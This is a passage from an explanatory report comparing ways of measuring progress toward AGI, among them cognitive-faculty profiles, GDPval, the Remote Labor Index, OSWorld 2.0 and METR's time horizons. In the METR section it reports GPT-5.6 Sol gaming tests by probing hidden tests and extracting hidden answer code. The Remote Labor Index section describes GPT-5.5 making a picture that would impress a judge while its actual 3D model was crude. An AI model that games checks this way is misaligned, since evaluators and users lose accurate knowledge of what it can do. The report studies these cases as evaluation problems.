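The two lists of ten are quite different. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics each have a heading in Hendrycks and colleagues' score, and they supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. None of them has its own heading in DeepMind's list, where factual knowledge, for instance, comes under memory. Speed makes up a tenth of the earlier score, but Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware. They want examiners to measure it separately. If somebody did average DeepMind's ten faculties, a model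 with GPT-5's strengths could get a very different score.

Examiners would first give the system a broad set of tasks aimed at particular faculties. The tasks should be held out of the system's training data, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results. Tasks should also vary in format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. The examiners would then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools, and calculate the percentage of adults the system outperforms in each faculty. If the system does better than 620 of 1,000 adults on the attention tasks, it is at the 62nd percentile for attention. The percentiles for all ten faculties make up its cognitive profile.

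The human sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The 2023 levels compared systems with skilled adults, so this change could alter a system's rating considerably. The broad sample suits basic faculties such as attention, which everybody uses, but it would be a lenient standard for specialist work.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on the others, so the real share would be larger, but most of the sample would still fail to meet a standard that sounds like the level of an average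 person.

The three profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems. One has serious weaknesses, one beats the median on every faculty, and one beats everybody in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues did not score a real model because they do not think existing benchmarks are good enough. Many are public and therefore open to contamination, and existing benchmarks leave large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The researchers say they are working with academics to build private tests.

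### Whether a map of human abilities suits machines

Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. both assume that a list of abilities based on studies of people is a sensible basis for testing a machine. Morris et al. had already warned that many psychological tests might not measure the same thing in a computing system. Psychologists grouped human abilities largely by which test scores correlate across people, and different scores may correlate across machines. For example, a person who can solve university calculus problems can nearly always remember a phone number for two days, but GPT-5 could solve the problems and could not remember the number.

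Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the human pattern may not carry over to AI. In people, performance on puzzles that require on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give those puzzles extra weight. Because this may not hold for AI, they give each of the ten abilities the same 10% weight. This is a reasonable defense of the weights, but it doesn't justify the choice of abilities. If the skills within each of the ten groupings are not correlated in machines, weighting the groupings equally is as arbitrary as any other weighting. Hendrycks and colleagues do cite research which found that many abilities of AI systems rise with the amount of computing used in training. This suggests that machine abilities are correlated to some extent, but they could be correlated without falling into the same ten groups.

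A human test can also be too easy to distinguish between machines. The tests of working memory for text use short lists, because people struggle with long ones. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks, even though GPT-5 was much better at handling long documents. That difference appeared in their reading scores instead. Other machine abilities have no human counterpart. People take in writing through their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives text directly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

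They also concede that some parts of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably have abilities missing from the list. They present the ten faculties as a starting point for later researchers to revise. Their defence is that the list describes only what a system can do, not how it does it. Since nearly everybody defines AGI by comparison with people, a list of what people can do is a natural place to look for gaps in a machine's abilities.

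This defence is sound, but examiners have to apply it consistently. Suppose a system saves notes to a file at the end of each session and reads them at the start of the next. Burnell and colleagues want to judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, and they favour testing a system together with its built-in tools, so they could give this one a good score. Hendrycks and colleagues want external tools off and regard reliance on search and long inputs as a way of hiding a weakness, so they might well give it a zero. The zero that pulled down GPT-5's geometric mean depends partly on this decision.

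A list of mental abilities may help researchers find a system's gaps without reliably predicting what a system with no gaps can do. Burnell and colleagues argue that a serious weakness in any faculty would probably stop a system from doing some things that most people can do. For example, they expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long projects. They also say that researchers still have to demonstrate such links, and that good scores on mental tests are no substitute for testing a system on the job it will do.

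## Tests on paid professional work

Examiners can also test a system on paid work. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work", so these tests are an obvious way to check the company's claims. Two of them came out in autumn 2025, and their results seemed to contradict each other. On GDPval, a benchmark of mostly office tasks, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's nearly half the time. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, the best system reached that standard on 2.5% of projects.

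### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) drew the tasks in OpenAI's *GDPval* from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and together make up about three-quarters of it. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. To identify these, they had the model GPT-4o label the tasks listed in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, counting frequent and important tasks more heavily. The list includes lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also registered nurses.

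Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work by an expert. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote. The manager gets a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the launch results come from 220 that OpenAI has made public.

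To grade a task, an expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

The "win or tie" rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the model's work or rates the two as equal. Claude Opus 4.1, from Anthropic, had the highest rate at launch, 47.6%. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham put the top rate at 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%.

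Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scores well above that, but at that tie rate a model scoring 47.6% would be 9.4 percentage points short of matching the experts.

A win means that an expert preferred the whole document, including its appearance. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, but Opus 4.1 was particularly good at formatting and slide layout and scored higher overall. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and its formatting more carefully, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

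When the researchers asked other experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but worse than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

Even a high win rate may save an employer less than expected, because somebody has to check the work. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But reviewing its work took an expert 109 minutes, and the researchers assumed that the expert would redo the whole task whenever GPT-5 lost, which was 61% of the time. The expected time per task is therefore:

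4 minutes for the model + 109 minutes for review + 0.61 × 404 minutes for redoing lost tasks ≈ 360 minutes

This saves only about 11% of the expert's time. If a model succeeded 74% of the time and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 220 minutes, a saving of nearly half. The formula leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which could cancel the saving in a field such as medicine.

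### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from jobs that freelancers had already done. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, who received $41 on average for each sample of past work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each of the 240 projects in the final set includes a written brief, any files needed for the job, and the work the professional produced.

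For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features from a set of photographs. Another project was to arrange *Singing in the Rain* for a particular list of instruments. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but a few large projects raised those averages. The median was 11.5 hours and $200.

Three human evaluators compare the system's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority decides whether the system passes. It passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. Evaluators don't penalize a minor flaw if the professional's work has a similar one. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that the system passes.

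Manus, an AI agent, had the highest rate at launch, 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total, or 1.2% of the work by value. Many failures by Manus and its rivals were easy to spot. One system delivered an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the top score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both report 16.1% for Fable 5. Because the sample has only 240 projects, a score of 15.8% is compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 20%.

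Part of the rise since launch probably came from a better harness. In the first round, most systems had an hour per project and little specialist software. In the latest round, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run. The best systems still fail about five projects in six.

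| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them from their own work | Mostly past freelance jobs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, videos, audio and designs |
| Condition for passing | An expert prefers the system's work or calls it a tie | The work matches the professional's and a client would accept it |
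| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in 2026 | 74% (February) | 15.8% (July) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

The same model can score very differently on the two benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, but 2.5% on the RLI. Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this gap, though some matter much less than they appear to.

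**How fully the task is specified.** GDPval's requests contain nearly everything a worker needs to know, and the experts who graded the tasks considered 89% of them well specified. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it shorter requests that left out details such as where to find the data. In an ordinary job, people have to work out many such details themselves, so GDPval probably overstates how well models would do there. But the RLI's briefs also contain all the necessary information, so specification doesn't explain why its scores are so much lower than GDPval's.

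A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, places tasks from banking, consulting and law among irrelevant files and half-finished projects. The best model scored 30% in February 2026, although the tasks take experts only two hours on average. Messy surroundings may be a serious obstacle for models, but the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the mess.

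The RLI's projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but length doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap between models' results on the two tests. Although models do worse on GDPval's longer tasks, the newer models do no worse on the RLI's long projects than on its short ones, and perhaps slightly better. The Center for AI Safety concluded that human working time is a poor guide to difficulty across such varied work. For example, current models can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

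The most important difference is probably in **file formats and type of work**. Most of GDPval's tasks involve research and writing, which suit language models, and the results are usually office documents. The RLI's projects mostly produce visual or audio work. To check a 3D model of a ring, for example, a system has to open it in the right program, rotate it and notice if the prongs holding the stone are badly shaped. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because systems couldn't check and correct their own work.

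The RLI's designers also widened the gap by leaving out content writing, on the grounds that AI could already do many of those projects. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to track future progress, but the resulting automation rate understates how much freelance work as a whole AI can do. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* likewise attributes the difference between the two benchmarks to the content and context of the tasks.

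GDPval's graders work in the relevant occupation and spend over an hour on each comparison. The RLI uses trained evaluators and subject experts, who took 11 minutes on average in the first round. Evaluators who work quickly are more likely to miss a subtle flaw than to see one that isn't there, so the shorter evaluations should, if anything, have raised the RLI's scores.

Replacing the human judges with AI would have changed the results much more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human evaluators'. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It used an image generator to make a picture that would have impressed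 a judge who looked at nothing else, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

Neither GDPval nor the RLI awards points for finishing part of a task. But GDPval graders compare a model's document with a human's, so a flawed one can win if the human's is worse. RLI evaluators fail a project if they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, so an animation missing one of its ten scenes may score the same as a blank file. Mazeika and colleagues therefore publish a second rating based on which of two systems came closer to finishing each project. This rating showed steady improvement between models even though nearly all of their work was still unacceptable.

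### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

Partial credit can greatly change a score, as on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can use a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% under a rule that counts only fully completed tasks. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra under a rule that gives partial credit. Because the rules differ, the two scores don't show that computer use improved more than threefold in one summer.

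Suppose each task consists of updating ten customer records, and a system always updates nine correctly and skips the last one. It scores 90% with partial credit and 0% if only completed tasks count. A second system that updates all ten records in half of the tasks and none in the other half scores 50% under both rules. The first system is better if an employee will check the records anyway, and the second is better if nobody will and errors would do serious harm. Partial credit is useful for measuring progress, but a claim that a system can replace a worker has to be based on the share of tasks it completes.

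OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the best in the world at using a computer, and it may well be. But the 72.6% score doesn't show how much better it is than Opus 4.8, because the two models were scored under different rules.

The same caution applies to two other results that the AGI Society lists among OpenAI's figures for Astra, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between the scores doesn't mean that Astra is better at one kind of work than another. A score of 59.3% also doesn't mean that Astra could do 59.3% of a job.

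### An AI that ran a shop

An examiner could let an AI run a business and look at the accounts instead of grading separate tasks. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved employees' leave requests without considering whether the shop could spare them. Huxiu blames poor judgment and points out that people still had to bear the consequences.

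The loss by itself is weak evidence, because many new shops lose money at first and there was no similar shop under a human manager for comparison. The unpaid rent and the careless approval of leave are more informative. Neither task requires much knowledge, and a model could probably write a good leave policy if asked. But running the shop also required noticing that a leave request affected next week's staffing, and that the rent was due even if nobody mentioned it. A benchmark made of separate, fully specified tasks hardly tests whether a model notices such things.

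Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, came close to running a similar trial with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he describes telling the model to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about upcoming local park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and prepared a marketing plan and prices.

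Mollick would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before the business opened, because he worried that it would charge customers for something poor. He suspects that the business could work with a few hours of human help a week. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model can plan a business, but it doesn't show that the model can run one. The plan would probably score well on GDPval, since it is a finished document that an expert can compare with another.

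### How much paid work the tests cover

GDPval covers 44 occupations from a list of 831 in US wage data, and together they pay about $3 trillion a year. However, five occupations can't represent a whole sector, and the benchmark tests only part of each occupation. Its 220 public tasks involve 208 (14%) of the 1,470 job tasks that the researchers counted in O*NET. They exclude physical work, communication with other people, proprietary software, and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge.

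Registered nurses, for example, earn a total of $323 billion, about a tenth of the $3 trillion. GDPval's tasks all involve work at a computer, so a model could match nurses on every one without being able to turn a patient over in bed or notice that he has become confused since the morning. It would be wrong to count all of the nurses' pay as payment for work the model can do.

The RLI covers a narrower range of work, with projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories plus a few uncommon types from elsewhere. The designers left out tutoring and other work that involves talking to the client, jobs that need a team, most legal work, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a system that scored 100% could still do worse than people at the excluded work.

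This also limits what a low score can show. Freelance animation and 3D design are a small part of the economy, so a system that failed at all of them could still outperform people at most economically valuable work. The 15.8% score is strong evidence against the claim that AI can do nearly any remote job, but much weaker evidence that AI falls short of OpenAI's definition, which requires only "most" work.

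GDPval covers a wider range of occupations, but a high score on it shows that a model can do many of a job's tasks well, which is different from doing the job. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with top scores on these benchmarks would change how people work without replacing them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time deciding what they need, giving instructions and checking the results, as many programmers already do. Mollick's own definition of AGI covers most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, but he says it leaves out most actual jobs because using a computer is only one part of them.

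Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to infer more from high scores. A calculator could replace people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been tuned to the test, would probably have general abilities that it could apply to new jobs. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the condition about tuning, because the imagined office system could also do most current office jobs and still needed forty thousand examples to learn a new tax.

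OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting as people use more AI, and that clients set larger budgets for projects involving AI. If clients stop paying for jobs that AI can do and commission harder ones instead, a system could score higher every year on the RLI's fixed set of past projects while the share of current freelance work it can do stays the same.

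## How long a task a system can finish: METR's time horizon

On the Remote Labor Index, the time a project took a person was a poor predictor of whether an AI could do it. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found a much clearer pattern in software work. The longer a task takes a skilled person, the less often AI systems complete it. METR uses this pattern to measure a system's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

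The AGI Society lists this measure among proposed tests of general intelligence. METR designed it to track progress, not to certify AGI, but forecasters often use it to estimate when AGI will arrive.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take people a few seconds. One task that takes people nearly an hour is working out a conversion rule from examples and writing a program that applies it. An eight-hour task is making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every attempt.

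To time most of the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, it counts as a 60-minute task. The researchers then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

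p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the system completes a task that takes people time t, H is the system's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half for any value of b.

Take Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On the original tasks, METR put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Substituting these values gives b:

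0.8 = 1 / (1 + (27/289)^b), so (27/289)^b = 0.25 and b ≈ 0.58

This curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. It puts Opus 4.5's chance of success at 43% on a task that takes a person eight hours and at 22% on one that takes a 40-hour week.

METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task and that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. People often mistake the time horizon for how long an AI can work unattended. Many short tasks do not add up to a long one, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

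### How much reliability to require

The 50% success rate is a choice, and a stricter one shortens the horizon drastically. The curve for Opus 4.5 gives these values:

| Success rate required | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last three rows extend the curve beyond what METR's data can support, so they are not measurements of Opus 4.5. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The 7-second estimate is probably too low, since even the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about 100% on the tasks that take people up to 30 seconds.

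*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Under this model, with a half-life (50% horizon) of 289 minutes, Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found. METR's curve and the constant-risk model give different horizons, but under either one, going from 50% to 99% reliability shortens the horizon by more than 98%.

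Anyone who wants to use a time horizon as a threshold for AGI therefore has to specify a success rate as well as a length. The right rate depends on how much harm a failure does. A programmer who can test the results and throw away failures may find a 50% success rate very useful. But suppose a project has ten independent stages, nobody checks the work between them, and one failure ruins the project. A system that succeeds at each stage half the time will finish about one project in a thousand. At 80% per stage it will finish about 11% of projects, and at 99% it will finish about 90%.

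METR answers the complaint that 50% is a low bar by arguing that the trend hardly depends on the threshold. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly. This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't make a 50% success rate good enough for replacing a worker.

A 50% success rate can also be an average of tasks that a model reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time, but trying again is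 unlikely to help much with tasks that the model always fails.

### Results from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In this table, the values up to Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last two come from METR's later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
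| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

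The doubling time depends on where the trend begins. It is 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of 17.

Some of this apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the original set, compared with 89 on the new one. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But progress since 2024 was faster than the long-run trend on both sets.

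### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To measure a 20-hour horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks of about that length, including many that the system fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and the newest models can complete most of the set. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May 2026, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

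The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. When people did attempt a long task, often fewer than half succeeded, and METR counts only the times from successful attempts. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates the models' horizons.

By the same formula, the people METR hired have a time horizon of only about an hour and a half. The pay scheme encouraged them to give up early on tasks they might fail, and Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low. Several models have far exceeded it, but this isn't good evidence that they are better than software professionals.

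The statistical method also matters more as systems near the top of the scale. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction of an error in how METR fitted its curves, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones. The January estimates in the table above predate this correction.

In its defence, METR says it trusts the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too high, but the rate of growth may still be right. This argument works for errors that affect all models equally, but less well for errors in the lengths of the longest tasks, because those errors mainly affect the newest models and can therefore change the slope.

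On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update found some abilities are still improving exponentially.

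### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different horizons from the same data. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would determine its score. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

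| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. This rule may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting the attempts as successes may overstate its ability, because the model gets credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, and the top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work.

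The usual rule suits someone who wants to know how much work the model will deliver, because a program that passes its tests only by cheating is useless to a customer. It is less suitable for estimating what the model could do if it stopped cheating. METR also believes that the prompt and the task's wording affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might have produced a different horizon.

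METR (2026) considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### From a trend to a date

A forecaster can turn the trend into a date by choosing a target horizon and counting the doublings needed to reach it. If the horizon is now H₀ and keeps doubling every D days, it will reach the target H after D × log₂(H/H₀) days.

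Kwa and colleagues chose a target of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. They cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most experts on any task, when the experts have a month to do it, would surpass people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. METR's target covers only software tasks, so reaching it would not by itself show that a system had met Ngo's broader standard. In 2025, the researchers' central estimate was that AI would reach the 167-hour target in mid-2029.

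From the 320 minutes of Opus 4.5, a 167-hour horizon is about five doublings away. Counting from that model's release, the three doubling times give these dates:

| Trend used | Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

An error in today's horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were only 160 minutes, the date would be one doubling later, or 131 days on the middle trend. If the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would also double. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about three and a half doublings for this model, or roughly 15 months on the middle trend.

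*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends similar trend lines to horizons of a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear of 2,000 hours. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and describes the results as extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace software products. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also plots a slowdown scenario, in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

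Using the trend to predict when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company, requires another assumption about how long a horizon such a system would need. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. But the trend can't establish whether a month-long horizon on METR's tasks might be enough to automate a company's programming, or whether the company might need a horizon of years because its real projects are messier.

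AGI is even harder to place on the chart. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI able to complete every task that human experts can, at or above the chosen success rate, would have an infinite horizon, because no human task would be too long for it. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so a forecaster has to either treat some finite horizon as close enough to AGI or assume that the doublings get faster.

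That second assumption greatly affects the date. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. An endless series of doublings would then take 131 / 0.1 = 1,310 days in total, so the horizon would become infinite in about three and a half years. If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the last, it would take about seven years. METR's data are far too noisy to distinguish between the two rates.

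There is some evidence for faster doublings. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Kwa and colleagues expected such automation to speed up the trend, and limits on computing power to slow it somewhat. Forecasters have underestimated progress before. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member wrote in February 2026 that their January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

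### From software tasks to ordinary work

METR has tried to answer the objection that its tasks are nearly all about software. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar trends support the claim that progress is broad. But a system with a 16-hour horizon in software may have a horizon of minutes in other work, so no single horizon can establish the breadth that most definitions of AGI require.

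The comparison with people also depends on how well those people know the job. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's own software to both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. On work like this, a 320-minute horizon would correspond to between 18 and 64 minutes of a maintainer's time. METR therefore tells readers to compare its horizons with the work of a new hire or freelancer, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

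Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of mess, such as a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the systems' success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. They reply to this objection that systems improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. That is encouraging for the trend, but even the messier tasks were less messy than writing a good research paper.

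Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap has started to distort forecasts. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees work with AI inside their companies, and finds much shorter horizons than on METR's benchmark. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A few months is a short time to judge a trend, but these were real research tasks, which METR's original set could only approximate.

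Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests one reason why results on the benchmark might differ from results in the workplace. It found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. In its November update, METR tested models on some work that is harder to check. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

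## ARC-AGI: learning unfamiliar tasks

Developers can train a model to program by rewarding correct answers, so METR's horizons partly reflect how much of this training the models have had. Chollet objected to this kind of evidence in 2019, when he proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead of how skilled it is and released a set of puzzles with the proposal. ARC Prize, a foundation he later helped start, has extended the puzzles into a series that includes the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and the small video games of ARC-AGI-3.

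Chollet's formula for intelligence averages over many tasks, but at its core is a ratio:

efficiency = difficulty of generalization / (priors + experience)

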